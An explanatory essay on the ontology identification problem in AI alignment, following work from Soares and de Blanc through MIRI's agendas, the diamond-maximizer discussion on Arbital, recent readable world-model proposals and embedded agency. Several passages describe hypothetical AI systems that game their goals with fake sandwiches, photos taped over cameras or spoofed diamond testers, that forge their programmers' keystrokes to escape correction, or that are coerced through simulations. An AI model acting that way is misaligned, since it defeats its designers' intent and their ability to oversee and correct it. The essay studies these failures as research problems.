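In their formal statement of the problem, Soares and Fallenstein ask how one can find the ontology of a goal inside a given world-model, and which types of world-model make this possible.

On the first, they observe that atoms are easier to locate in a program that simulates atomic physics than in one that simulates quantum physics. Soares finds it plausible that any detailed model of our world contains something that roughly corresponds to atoms, much as a model made of atoms contains something that corresponds to water, but he expects the correspondence to be convoluted and full of edge cases. He describes the things our goals refer to as "flawed and leaky abstractions", so even a perfect method could not find an exact match.

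This version of the problem provides less information than de Blanc's did. It supplies only an ontology for the goal, which might be just a definition, and not a complete old model. If the manufacturer has defined the kitchen as the room where people cook but has never built a model of how kitchens behave, de Blanc's formula has no old model to compare with the new one.

The second question is useful to designers because they can choose what kind of world-model an agent uses. Solomonoff's programs look like a poor choice, because two programs that print the same bits may have nothing in common internally. The shortest program that predicts the vacuum cleaner's camera images might never store anything that corresponds to a room. A designer could allow only models with explicit levels, such as rooms, furniture and surface points. The agent would then predict badly wherever the world did not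 fit those levels, and the gain in readability might not justify the loss in accuracy. Neither paper specifies which types of model would be suitable. Soares calls de Blanc's work a preliminary examination and describes the problem as open.

### Naturalized induction

The other problem under realistic world-models is *naturalized induction*, or how an agent should learn about a world that contains and computes it. Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* (2020), an index of posts he began writing in 2013, describes the goal as an algorithm that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as made of the same physical stuff as everything else it believes in.

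Solomonoff's definitions don't work for an embedded agent. Almost none of the programs in $T$, the set of possible worlds, contain the agent, so it would be strange to test the agent on all of them. Restricting the set to programs that do contain it would require a good definition of what it means for a program to contain an algorithm, and nobody has one. The set should also include the real world, whatever that turns out to be. Present-day physics seems computable to any desired precision, but Soares points out that physicists were once just as confident in Newtonian physics. Success is also hard to define, because an embedded agent might build itself a better sensor or rearrange its surroundings to make them easier to predict, and it isn't obvious whether either should raise its score. Whatever set replaces $T$ will also need a new simplicity weighting.

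Even when limited to a realistic size, Solomonoff's predictor cannot model a world that contains it. Suppose it considers only programs that run for at most a million steps between one observation and the next. To simulate a thousand such programs, it may need a billion steps. Any program that simulates a world containing the predictor must also run those billion steps, which exceeds the limit. No such world is therefore among the predictor's hypotheses, and it assigns probability zero to its own existence. Soares concludes that embedded agents must reason about worlds they cannot compute, which is a form of logical uncertainty.

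Soares illustrates further difficulties of acting in such a world with the Heating Up game. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or it can crack the box and take them all, but cracking it requires a very long computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Legg and Hutter's test can't represent this game, because its environment receives only the agent's actions and so can't depend on how much heat the agent gave off while choosing them. To score an agent on the game, one would have to find the agent inside the world and work out what that piece of hardware could have done, which is again the problem of counterfactuals.

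Ontology identification is a separate problem from naturalized induction. A device that only made predictions about a world containing it would face naturalized induction, but it would have nothing to identify because it would have no goal. AIXI is outside its world, so it does not face naturalized induction. But if its designers replaced its rewards with a goal about the floor, it would still have to identify the floor in each of the programs it uses to model the world.

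### Learning a goal from labeled examples

MIRI released *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares 2015), the last of six reports on the agenda, a week after the report on world-models. It considers agents that learn what to value by generalizing from outcomes that people have labeled good or bad. If the labels are attached to parts of the agent's world-model, they become useless when the model changes.

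Soares imagines programmers who write a tool that finds carbon atoms in a system's first world-model. The system then adopts a nuclear model, in which the basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no carbon atoms in the new model, so the system rates every outcome the same. Soares argues that the system would then act on the tiny remaining probability that carbon atoms are fundamental after all. Armstrong, by contrast, expected an agent that cannot affect its utility to stop acting.

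The expected-utility formula shows why. Suppose the vacuum cleaner gives its new map a probability of 0.999999 and the old map of three rooms one in a million. Every action has the same utility $c$ under the new map, so

$$EU(a)=0.999999\,c+0.000001\,EU_{\text{old}}(a)$$

The first term is the same for every action, so it can't affect the choice. The robot therefore does whatever would be best if the old map were right, even though it is almost certain the map is wrong.

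To avoid this, Soares suggests that the agent keep its training examples and reinterpret them whenever its model improves. The manufacturer could store a thousand camera images labelled "clean kitchen" or "dirty kitchen". Each new world-model would include an explanation of how these images came about, and the agent could attach the labels to whatever was in front of the camera according to that explanation. This is utility rebinding that relies on the sensor data staying the same, just as de Blanc's method relied on the agent keeping the same sensors.

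This is difficult because an image has many causes. A clean floor, the light it reflected and a pattern of charge on the camera chip were all present whenever the manufacturer wrote "clean kitchen". If the label attaches to the charge pattern, the photograph over the lens again counts as a clean kitchen. Soares thought the approach was promising but needed new ideas before anyone could formalize it. He suspected that it would require multi-level world-models, because people rarely think about their surroundings at the level of atoms. He wrote that any research on building such models from sense data could lead to progress.

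### Goals about the environment in the 2016 agenda

In 2016 Jessica Taylor led a second MIRI agenda, on systems that resemble present-day machine learning. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* lists eight research areas: noticing when training data leave a case ambiguous, imitating humans robustly, helping overseers judge a system's actions, pursuing goals about the environment, learning conservative concepts, limiting side effects, optimizing no harder than necessary, and removing incentives to deceive people or compete for resources. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues left decision theory and the rest of reliable agent design to the 2014 agenda, which they still considered valuable.

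"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (2016) illustrates the problem of environmental goals with a system that should put a sandwich in a room. Its designers train it with a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food. The system could satisfy all three with a printed picture of a sandwich, a rock of the right weight and a trick that fools the person. The training data do not show whether the designers wanted this or a real sandwich.

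Earlier proposals by Daniel Dewey and Bill Hibbard modified AIXI to learn a utility function over states of the world. Programmers would have to supply the type of the world-state, a prior over utility functions, and a model of how utility functions relate to what the agent observes. Tom Everitt and Hutter showed how to supply this model in some cases by treating rewards as evidence about the utility function. The type of the world-state, which is the ontology, remained unspecified, so these proposals assume what ontology identification was supposed to provide.

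Taylor and colleagues sketch a way to manage without naming the goal's terms at all. Their system has learned a world-model with a very large set of states. A person puts a sandwich in the room while the system watches, and the designers note which state $G$ the system thinks the world is in. A function $\phi$ (unrelated to de Blanc's) then compresses each state into a short list of numbers, and the utility of a state $s$ depends on how close its list is to that of $G$:

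$$U(s)=-\lVert\phi(s)-\phi(G)\rVert$$

The highest possible utility is zero, which the system gets in any state that $\phi$ does not distinguish from $G$. The result therefore depends on what information $\phi$ preserves. Taylor and colleagues propose choosing $\phi$ so that future observations are easy to predict from $\phi(s)$. The real sandwich and the printed picture look the same from the camera's current position but would look different if the system moved the camera, so $\phi$ should distinguish them.

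This fails if the system plugs its own sensors into a virtual world. In a good enough simulation, every future observation would be the same as with a real sandwich, whatever the system did next, so $\phi$ need not separate the two. Taylor and colleagues suggest requiring $\phi$ to change slowly. Just before the simulation takes over, the system could still back out and see an empty table, so $\phi$ should place that moment far from the real sandwich, say at a distance of 10. If $\phi$ can move by at most 1 per time step, the first moment inside the simulation must be at a distance of at least 9.

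But a limit on each step doesn't limit the total. Every later moment in the simulation is also followed by the same observations as a real sandwich would be, so $\phi$ can predict best by drifting toward the value it would have for a real sandwich, and it could get there within ten steps. The limit also causes errors when the system really makes the sandwich, because putting it on a table changes the room quickly and a slow $\phi$ would register the change late. The formula also rewards resemblance to $G$ in every respect that $\phi$ records. If $\phi$ records where the person was standing, because this helps to predict the camera image, the system has a reason to keep the person there. Taylor and colleagues present the idea as worth exploring and say that it still needs formal and experimental study.

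They do not apply it to changes of world-model, though it would suit that purpose. Any world-model predicts observations, so the designers could compute a new $\phi$ for each model and use the recorded sensor data to find $G$ again. The function is also an abstraction in Wentworth's later sense, with questions about future observations as its queries.

### Concepts learned from examples

Even if a goal's ontology never changes, the goal can go wrong because the system has learned the wrong boundary for a concept. Taylor and colleagues imagine training a system on detailed three-dimensional scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to make screwdrivers. The simplest rule separating the two sets may also admit extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to produce. The narrowest rule admits only the 10,000 originals, so the system could never make a new one. Taylor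 and colleagues wanted a *conservative concept* that lies between these extremes and excludes strange cases.

Training a classifier and asking for the object it is most confident about does not achieve this. In a talk that MIRI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor gives a well-known example of a classifier that correctly labeled a picture a panda with 57% confidence, then labeled it a gibbon with 99% confidence after researchers made a tiny change to it. A system that searches for high scores will tend to find such errors. Another option is to train one program to make screwdrivers and a second to distinguish them from the originals, but the second may do so by irrelevant details, such as a shade of paint that the first cannot obtain. Taylor and colleagues were unsure whether conservative concepts are "a natural kind", meaning a category with a real boundary that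 researchers could hope to define.

They also considered accepting only unambiguously positive cases, which requires a system that can detect ambiguity. Taylor describes one formal version, "Knows What It Knows" learning, as a game. For each example, the learner either estimates the probability that a person would apply the label or flags the case as ambiguous and sees a label. It loses if any estimate is off by more than a fixed margin, and it should not flag too many cases. The learner keeps every hypothesis that has done well so far and flags a case when their predictions differ. It can win with high probability when the set of hypotheses is small or has a simple linear form.

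The guarantee assumes that the correct hypothesis is in the set. Taylor calls this unrealistic, because a learner's hypotheses have to fit inside its head and the universe does not. She was studying a weaker assumption, which she writes as

$$Q(f)\ge\tfrac{1}{k}P(f)$$

Here $f$ is a possible labeling rule, $Q$ is the probability the learner gives it, and $P$ is the probability a better-informed learner would give it. With $k=1000$, the learner must initially give at least 0.01% to any rule that the better-informed learner would give 10%. Her early results suggested that a learner could avoid catastrophic mistakes under this assumption in some settings. Even this assumption can fail in an ontological crisis. If the learner can only express rules about rooms, and the right rule is about surface points, the learner gives the right rule a probability of zero and no value of $k$ is large enough.

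Another of the eight areas, human imitation, might make ontology identification unnecessary. A system that copied what a person would do with a mop would not need to find the kitchen in its own model. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *a sketch of a value learning sovereign* wrote that the ways he knew of avoiding a related problem would also avoid ontology identification, "by cashing everything out in terms of human behavior". But he thought imitation would work well only if the person could model the world and plan as well as the AI could, and people's inability to do this is much of the reason for building a very capable AI.

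### What the agendas produced

MIRI rated its own progress each year against its expectations. The ratings come from MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) and MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017):

| Research area | 2015: expected | 2015: achieved | 2016: expected | 2016: achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | Modest | Sizable | Sizable | Sizable |
| Decision theory | Modest | Modest | Modest | Modest |
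| Vingean reflection | Modest | Modest | Limited | Modest to strong |
| Error tolerance | Modest | Limited | Modest | Limited |
| Value specification | Limited | Limited | Modest | Weak to modest |

The two reviews have no row for ontology identification. The 2014 agenda listed it with naturalized induction under realistic world-models, but the reviews include only naturalized induction, which they combine with logical uncertainty. Neither review reports a result on ontology identification. The closest entries are Soares's report on world-models and a paper by Kaj Sotala on how an AI could learn human concepts, both of which MIRI lists as work from before 2015.

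The main result was in logical uncertainty. In late 2015 and early 2016, MIRI's researchers found one algorithm whose probabilities are consistent with known logical relations, so the probabilities of two mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1. Another algorithm learns from patterns, and after processing enough digits of π it predicts that 3s and 8s are equally common. The two methods seemed incompatible until Scott Garrabrant found *logical induction*, which does both. It also solved several problems in Vingean reflection that had been stalled for years.

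Decision theory advanced in smaller steps. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources and used it to extend the earlier results on cooperating programs to them. Garrabrant conjectured a link between counterfactuals and proof lengths, but Sam Eisenstat showed that both the original conjecture and a revised version were false.

MIRI was still interested in ontology identification in October 2016. That month, in a question-and-answer thread on the Effective Altruism Forum (MIRI 2016), Soares listed five big open problems, including "identifying the referents of goals in realistic world-models". He said that logical induction was serious progress on two of the five, or perhaps three. Judging by the 2016 review, the two were logical uncertainty and reasoning about smarter agents, and nothing in the review suggests that the third was identifying the referents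 of goals.

Priorities explain part of the difference. MIRI gave value learning a low priority in 2015 and planned to do more in 2016, but its researchers spent much of that year writing up other results. The available tools probably mattered too. Soares's *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016) explains that MIRI studied uncertainty about logical sentences mainly because mathematicians already had a large body of theory for handling them. In the October thread, Taylor said that work on logical uncertainty began with a vague problem, which researchers turned into a list of formal requirements that they then tried to satisfy. The closest equivalent for ontology identification was de Blanc's three requirements for a map, which apply only when both ontologies are written out as complete models.

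## The diamond-maximizer problem

Soares had mentioned an amount of diamond as a goal that sounds concrete but still depends on a model of atoms. In the same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made diamond a test case in *Diamond maximizer* (2015). He asked for the description of a program that would create about as much diamond as any agent physically can, if it ran on a large enough computer. The computer can be hypothetical, because the question is only whether anyone can state what the program should compute.

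### Why diamond

He defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms that share electrons with exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, whatever its number of neutrons. The agent scores a whole history of the universe, $h$, by adding up the time $\tau_i$ that each carbon atom $i$ spends in this arrangement, as measured by a clock that travels with the atom:

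$$U(h)=\sum_i \tau_i(h)$$

An atom that stays in a diamond for a thousand years counts as much as a thousand atoms that each stay for one year.

Most goals people care about are much harder to define than diamond. Programmers who told an agent to make people happy would have to define happiness, and a powerful optimizer might satisfy their definition in a way nobody wanted. A definition of diamond leaves little room for this problem. If researchers can't specify a diamond maximizer even with unlimited computing power, the complexity of human values can't be the only thing that makes alignment hard.

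An early version of this definition mistakenly required three neighboring carbon atoms, and a reader, Malcolm Ocean, asked whether it should be four. Each carbon atom in graphite bonds to three others, so an agent with the early goal would have filled the universe with graphite instead of diamond.

On a physical computer, the agent would have to build helpers that share its goal and avoid damaging its own hardware. It would also face logical uncertainty and need a decision theory for dealing with agents that can predict its choices. Yudkowsky therefore describes a simpler *unreflective* diamond maximizer, which is Cartesian, has unlimited computing power and never meets such agents. He thinks the main remaining difficulty is probably ontology identification. This agent could compute the result of each action in every universe it considers, but it would still have no way to tell which outcome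 contains the most diamond.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented that the example was good to have at hand but doubted it was much easier than the problem people really care about.

### Looking for diamond in arbitrary programs

Arbital was a website that Yudkowsky started for discussing AI safety. Its article *Ontology identification problem* works through several designs for the unreflective agent and explains why each would fail. It distinguishes two gaps in the programmers' knowledge. They may not know what diamond ultimately consists of, since there may be further layers of physics below the proton. Or they may know this and still not know how the agent's model represents diamond.

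The obvious starting point is AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI that considers only programs shorter than $l$ bits that run for less than time $t$. The programmers want to replace its rewards with an amount of diamond. They know what each program's outputs mean, because the outputs have to match the bits that arrive from the agent's webcam, but they have no similar way to interpret the program's memory. One of the programs might contain an accurate model of every atom on Earth, but the programmers don't know its format, and there is no general rule for getting a count of carbon atoms from an arbitrary program.

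Arbital gives an extreme example. A program might predict the webcam well by simulating a large universe, finding an advanced civilization in it, and giving that civilization a reason to guess the next bit. To get the amount of diamond from this program, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, locate the civilization, interpret its thoughts and find a concept there that resembles diamond. Even then, this would work only if somebody in the civilization had already estimated how much diamond our world contains.

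Without a way to read the programs, the designers can only give AIXI-tl a goal about its percepts, which it could satisfy with pictures of diamonds.

### A universe made only of atoms

The next design restricts the hypotheses so that the programmers can read them. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. They build AIXI-atomic, which considers only simulated universes of classical atoms, all stored in one format. Each atom is a record with a number for its element and a list of the atoms it bonds to. A carbon atom inside a diamond is a 6 followed by a list of four 6s, so the utility function can count diamond in any future the agent simulates.

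Arbital's version of the problem includes some simplifying assumptions. The programmers patch classical physics by hand until it fits all observations so far. Each simulated universe contains one computer that runs the agent, and the agent knows how to convert the simulated light falling on its webcam into bits. This second assumption removes most of the problem of naturalized induction, since the agent never has to work out where it is in the world.

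The agent then sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. None of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. The simplest one that fits the data is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. But the utility function counts only the 6s in the outer universe that contains the computer. A diamond on the programmer's desk is now a pattern in the computer's memory and adds no utility. The agent would try to increase the amount of diamond in an outer universe that doesn't exist, and Arbital doesn't predict how it would do this.

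The programmers might conclude that they were too strict and add nuclear universes to the hypotheses. If they leave the utility function alone, it returns the same number for all the new universes, because none of them contains any 6s. As in Soares's example of the tool that finds no carbon atoms, this constant cannot affect the agent's choice, so only the atomic universes matter. Suppose that in those universes one plan yields 500 tons of diamond on average and another yields 300. If the nuclear universes have a probability of 0.99 and a utility of zero, the plans score 5 and 3. If the nuclear universes have a probability of zero, as in AIXI-atomic, the plans score 500 and 300. The agent picks the first plan in both cases, so an agent that is almost certain of nuclear universes but assigns them all the same utility behaves exactly like one that rules them out. Correcting the agent's beliefs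 therefore achieves nothing until the programmers also correct the utility function.

Present-day programmers know about quantum physics and would not make this particular mistake, but according to Arbital, people have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may have more to discover. A more ordinary change would come much sooner. A one-carat diamond contains about $10^{22}$ atoms, so an agent with limited memory would do better to store it as a single crystal with a mass and a shape. The utility function would then find no 6s in this improved model, even though the agent's physics had not changed.

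### What counts as carbon

A person who wanted diamonds and then learned about nuclei would simply decide that a carbon atom is one with six protons in its nucleus. Arbital calls the task of making an agent do the same the utility rebinding problem, and claims that nobody had proposed even a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's map was arguably a candidate, but it requires both ontologies to be specified as complete finite models, and AIXI-atomic's programmers have no nuclear model to supply.

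Even a formula might not be enough. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight. It forms the same bonds but is heavier, and it decays into nitrogen with a half-life of about 5,700 years. The atomic model has no neutrons, so the old goal cannot determine whether a carbon-14 diamond is worth making. Yudkowsky's definition settles this by allowing any number of neutrons, but he could write it only because he already knew about neutrons.

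Few people would mind how an agent classifies carbon-14, but Arbital compares the choice to asking how much people should care about chimpanzees. Someone who has met only humans and rocks can treat "person" as a basic category. Once they learn that minds have parts, they can describe a chimpanzee in full: it has a smaller frontal cortex than a human, it can plan and feel empathy, and it has no recursive language. These facts don't determine whether it counts as a person. Any rule that redefines "person" in terms of brain structure will give an answer, so whoever writes the rule makes a moral decision, perhaps without noticing. Arbital suggests that researchers could first ask how to rebind "carbon" in a world where carbon-12 was the only kind, and then find a way to detect doubtful cases and refer them to people.

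Pärnpuu's University of Tartu philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), divides the problem further. Some changes alter only how finely a model describes the same things, as when protons replace atoms, and these range from easy to extremely hard. Others change the context but not the level of detail, as with a pointing finger that is harmless in one culture and an insult in another. A goal may also turn out to have no object, such as finding the sister of someone who has none. Pärnpuu argues that each of these needs its own method, which is a reason to doubt that one rebinding formula could cover them all.

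Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default for the easier cases: if something people value turns out to consist of something else, they should value it under its new description. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Imagining particles doesn't feel warm, so someone might decide that warmth was never real and stop caring about it. The article recommends caring about the motion instead, and presents this as a claim about what people ought to do. Consistency alone doesn't settle this, because a person who stops caring about heat is as consistent as one who cares about moving particles. An agent that assigns the same utility to every nuclear universe is also consistent, so it has no reason to repair its goal. Its programmers would have to build in the default beforehand.

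The default is harder to apply when the old concept rested on a mistake. Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. Someone who believed that caloric was the valuable part of warmth should not look for the most similar fluid. They can start again from the feeling they had before they learned the theory. A utility function that counts 6s has no earlier feeling to return to, and only its programmers know why they wanted diamonds.

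### Restricting the hypotheses to causal models

AIXI-tl's programs are unreadable, and AIXI-atomic's universes are readable but can't directly describe the real one. Arbital therefore looks for a language that can express an explanation for any data, but gives every explanation a structure that a utility function can be applied to.

One example is the *dynamic Bayesian network*, which describes the world as a set of variables at each moment. Arrows run from each variable to those it directly influences at the next moment, with probabilities for each influence. One variable might stand for the stone on the table, another for the light it reflects and a third for a pixel. A utility function can follow the arrows back from the pixel to its causes, which it can't do in an arbitrary program.

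But the variables could also represent the parts of a computer, and that computer could run a simulation of the world in some other format. This is AIXI-atomic's giant computer again. The agent would prefer such a hypothesis whenever it was shorter. Suppose a direct description of the world in the chosen language takes $D$ bits, a computer written in that language takes $I$ bits, and the best program for that computer takes $E$ bits. The simulation gets more weight than the direct description if

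$$I+E<D$$

With $D=1{,}000{,}000$, $I=20{,}000$ and $E=80{,}000$, the simulation is 900,000 bits shorter and its weight is $2^{900{,}000}$ times as large. So a readable language helps only if the world is about as simple to describe directly in that language as in any other, allowing for the bits needed to describe the computer.

Arbital suggests that a richer language, with objects, causal relations and a hierarchy of categories based on similarity, might meet this condition. The simplest hypothesis that fits the data might then already contain diamond as "a natural category", and the utility function could look it up in a list. Of all the remedies, this one is closest to the later theory of natural abstractions, which also predicts that good models of the world will contain certain concepts whatever the agent's goal. But in 2015 this was only a hope, and Arbital offers no argument that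 diamond would be on the list. Even if it were, the utility function would still have to find the right entry.

The agent could locate diamond in its model by searching for a structure. The programmers would describe a carbon atom as a cluster of smaller things, six of each of three kinds (corresponding to electrons, protons and neutrons), and diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others in a tetrahedron. The agent would repeat the search whenever its model changed, so nobody would need to know in advance where the category is stored. However, the programmers would have to guess how an unknown model will represent atoms. AIXI-atomic's model contains nothing smaller than atoms, so the search would find nothing there. The description also decides a question of value by accident, because requiring six neutrons excludes carbon-14, which Yudkowsky's definition of diamond includes.

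### The causes of pictures of diamonds

If the model is causal, the programmers could instead show the agent labeled pictures of diamonds and tell it to value whatever caused them. This requires no theory of atoms, and it anticipates the pointers problem, the later question of what in a model corresponds to the unobserved things people care about. As with Soares's images of the kitchen, the agent has to pick the right cause out of many. Even the pressure deep in the Earth that formed the stone is a cause of the picture.

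Christiano raised a stranger objection. Suppose a superintelligent AI somewhere far away runs a million simulations of our AI, and our AI can't tell itself apart from the copies. If it gives itself and each copy equal weight, it will conclude that it is almost certainly one of the copies. The most probable cause of its pictures of diamonds is then whatever the distant AI has set up to cause them, and our AI will try to produce that. Just by running simulations, the distant AI could influence what happens in our entire region of the universe.

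Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* lists three conditions for this: our AI must reason about what causes its observations, its goal must depend on the answer, and it must expect distant superintelligences to care about what happens here and to use *logical decision theory*. An agent using this theory chooses as if its choice also determined what every accurate prediction of it will be. Our AI works out what the distant one would do and changes its beliefs accordingly, so the damage comes from its own reasoning, without any signal passing between the two. The unreflective diamond maximizer avoids this by assumption. For a real agent, the objection implies that the meaning of its goal depends partly on which decision theory other agents use.

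Christiano gave the problem low priority. He asked Arbital not to name it after him, since he thought several people had noticed it earlier, and he sympathized with researchers who found such scenarios a distraction. Rolf Nelson had already suggested that a friendly AI might use simulations to manipulate an unfriendly one. In the discussion, one commenter argued that an AI that repeatedly and wrongly expected to be in a simulation should learn from its mistakes. Another replied that the distant AI might really run the simulations. The belief would then be true for nearly all the copies, and a safeguard that only removes false beliefs would not remove it. Arbital recommends keeping less autonomous AIs from thinking about distant superintelligences, though a commenter considered this futile for sophisticated systems.

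### Asking the programmers

When several things in its model fit the description of diamond, the agent could ask the programmers which one they meant. Arbital recommends this over having the agent spread its efforts across all the candidates. But the agent also has to identify the programmers. If its goal defines them as beings made of carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, it can no longer identify the people who were supposed to correct it. Defining them by the keystrokes it receives avoids this, but the agent could then produce the keystrokes itself.

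A commenter on the page objected that no sensible design would define programmers inside a fixed ontology. A system would learn what a programmer is from its perceptions, and it could do so again if its model of physics changed. According to the commenter, Bostrom had independently made the same objection. The commenter argued that the problem arises only because diamond is such a simple goal that people are tempted to write a model of the world by hand, but accepted that getting agents to care about the world outside their sensors is a real problem.

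The objection is strong against AIXI-atomic, which nobody proposed building. It is weaker against the general problem, because a method that learns from perceptions still needs a way to specify which cause of those perceptions the goal refers to, even if the AI's model isn't built from atoms. Arbital concedes that designers may be able to avoid the problem in practice. They can rebind the goal by hand if the AI runs on known algorithms and changes its model slowly enough for people to read each update.

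### Dedicated senses

Animals seem to solve a similar problem without any of these remedies. They need sugar and fat and have no definition of either, but they find them with tongues and noses that respond to chemistry. Taste and smell are harder to fool than sight. Photographs and films imitate the look of things very well, while food manufacturers still struggle to replace sugar and fat. Designers could therefore give the agent a sensor that responds only to diamond and let it learn from there. Such a sensor would keep working through any change of world-model, as percepts always do.

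A common tester used by jewelers identifies diamond by how quickly a stone conducts heat. Glass fails the test, but moissanite, a form of silicon carbide, often passes. An agent that wanted to set off the tester would make moissanite if that were easier than making diamond, or send a suitable voltage down the cable. People do something similar when they use artificial sweeteners, which taste sweet without providing the energy that made sweetness worth detecting. A good sensor makes cheating harder, which may be enough for a weak agent, but the diamond maximizer has unlimited computing power.

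Sensors could also count the same diamond more than once. An animal cannot benefit twice from the same meal because eating uses up the food, but a diamond survives the test, so the agent could test one stone forever. A sensor that consumed the stones would prevent this, but only by destroying the diamonds. Yudkowsky's goal also includes diamonds that the agent will never touch, which it can count only with a world-model. Dedicated sensors might still help as a source of labels, since fewer things can set off a heat probe than can produce a picture of a diamond.

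### Readable world-models in 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals return to restricting the internal structure of hypotheses. *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, by the pseudonymous author Q Home (2025), quotes the structural description of carbon and asks why a language suited to such searches should exist. Q Home answers that people can only care about things they could in principle understand or influence, so the language has to cover only those. Things are easier to understand if they move slowly and smoothly, don't jump and have few parts. Designers would first look for a world-model built from the easiest variables, then for one that predicts better with slightly harder variables, and so on. Since each model resembles the one before it, they could follow the diamond from model to model. Q Home argues that this would work even if other kinds of mind did not share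 human concepts.

The ranking puts both real diamonds and images of diamonds at the top, but a diamond maximizer most needs to distinguish between them. Q Home expects that faking an image will usually involve harder variables than producing the real thing. For example, a robot that has to pile up stones in front of cameras could move stones or hack the cameras, and hacking is more complicated. But taping a photograph over the lens is as slow and smooth as moving a stone. The robot might still notice that its stones no longer affected its score, and under the proposal it would report this. A commenter objected that asking a simple AI to judge the plans of a more capable one "is almost just a restatement of the whole alignment problem". Q Home largely agreed, but held that the ranking, which nobody has yet formalized, adds a specific idea about how to do it.

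In *Research Agenda*, the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis (2025) wants to build a world-model without an agent, for people to read and use. A powerful compression process would look for the shortest description of a very large body of data in a language that people understand, such as Python. Ruthenis expects that the process may instead use a language of its own, which is the case where $I+E<D$. He argues that people could still follow this language, because the process has to define it in Python and every definition adds to the length. A large neural network would be a long definition, since the process would have to specify each parameter separately. A chain of small steps, each using terms already defined, would be shorter.

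However, short definitions are not always readable. A few lines of Python can define a simple machine that can run any program, and programs for that machine could be as opaque as AIXI-tl's. The argument therefore depends on the world having layers of repeated patterns, which a short description would define once and then reuse. Ruthenis takes this assumption from the theory of natural abstractions, and it makes the hope for natural categories more definite. He still expects some mess, such as code that is short at the expense of clarity. On the funding site Manifund, he lists ways the project could fail, and the first is that no easily specified search will recover a readable model. One of the three subproblems is to divide raw data into samples that share a structure, and in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* he calls the map of it "pretty blank".

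Working systems with readable models exist on a smaller scale. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. The agent writes part of its world-model in Python, including code that extracts objects, their types and their relations from what it observes. A programmer could look up an object type in this model, as AIXI-tl's designers wished to do with diamond. But the agent uses the types to explore and plan, and it has to work out each game's goal as it plays, so it has no predefined goal to carry over when the types change.

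*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) instead has people write the ontology. It names twelve processes for handling software security flaws, such as developing a patch and reviewing it, and uses them to derive both the agents' roles and the conditions that the system must always satisfy. Rebinding is unnecessary while the ontology stays fixed, and keeping it fixed is reasonable in such a narrow field. However, the safety conditions can refer only to what the ontology names, so they would not cover a harm that people left out of it, just as AIXI-atomic could not represent a nucleus.

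## World-models smaller than the world: the 2018 account of embedded agency

The diamond maximizer has unlimited computing power, so it can hold a complete model of every universe it considers. In 2018 MIRI's Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant asked what an agent can know about a larger world that contains it. They published *Embedded Agency* as a series of illustrated posts, then as a paper in 2019. *Embedded Agency* surveys open problems. It doesn't solve ontological crises, but it connects them to the limited size of every real agent.

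Demski and Garrabrant compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei, a Cartesian agent like AIXI, plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed set of inputs and outputs, is smaller than her world, can think about and modify herself, and is made of the same materials as everything else.

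"Embedded Agency" divides Emmy's difficulties into four parts. In decision theory, the problem is how to compare actions when her own choice is another fact about the world. In embedded world-models, which include ontological crises, it is how to model a world too large to fit in her head. In robust delegation, it is how to create a more intelligent successor, or become one, that still pursues her goals. In subsystem alignment, it is how to keep her own parts from working against her, including any she creates by accident while searching for solutions.

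### What fits inside an agent

An exact model of the world has to include the agent, and an exact model of the agent is as large as the agent, leaving no room to model anything else. Counting states leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the vacuum cleaner has one gigabyte of memory, or eight billion bits. That memory can be in $2^{8{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ states. The flat contains the memory as well as the floor, the furniture and the dust, so it has many possible states for each state of the memory. The vacuum cleaner therefore can't have a separate memory state for every state of the flat.

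Ordinary Bayesian learning starts with a large collection of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with what the agent observes. An agent can't start with such a collection if it can't store even one of the worlds in full.

Demski and Garrabrant add that if the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe have a short description, a small agent could still have the right model but work out its consequences only very roughly. Bayes' rule changes the weight of a hypothesis according to how probable the hypothesis made the latest observation. An agent that can't compute this probability doesn't know how much to change the weight, so logical uncertainty affects learning from a camera as well as learning mathematics. In the LessWrong discussion of *Embedded World-Models*, a reader asked whether an agent could manage with a rough simulation of its own behavior, as people seem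 to do when they imagine a future conversation. The reply was that the agent would then have to reason approximately about the results of its own computations, which again involves logical uncertainty.

### Learning when every hypothesis is false

Many guarantees about Bayesian learning assume *realizability*, which means that the agent gives the true environment a prior probability above zero. Game theorists say that such a prior has a *grain of truth*. One useful guarantee does without it. Let $\pi(h)$ be the prior probability of a hypothesis $h$, and let $e$ be everything the agent has observed so far. The agent's own probability for $e$ is a weighted average over all its hypotheses, so it is at least as large as the contribution of any one of them:

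$$P(e)=\sum_{h'}\pi(h')\,P(e\mid h')\ \ge\ \pi(h)\,P(e\mid h)$$

Taking negative logarithms turns this into a limit on the agent's total loss, measured as in Soares's score for predictors:

$$-\ln P(e)\ \le\ -\ln P(e\mid h)-\ln\pi(h)$$

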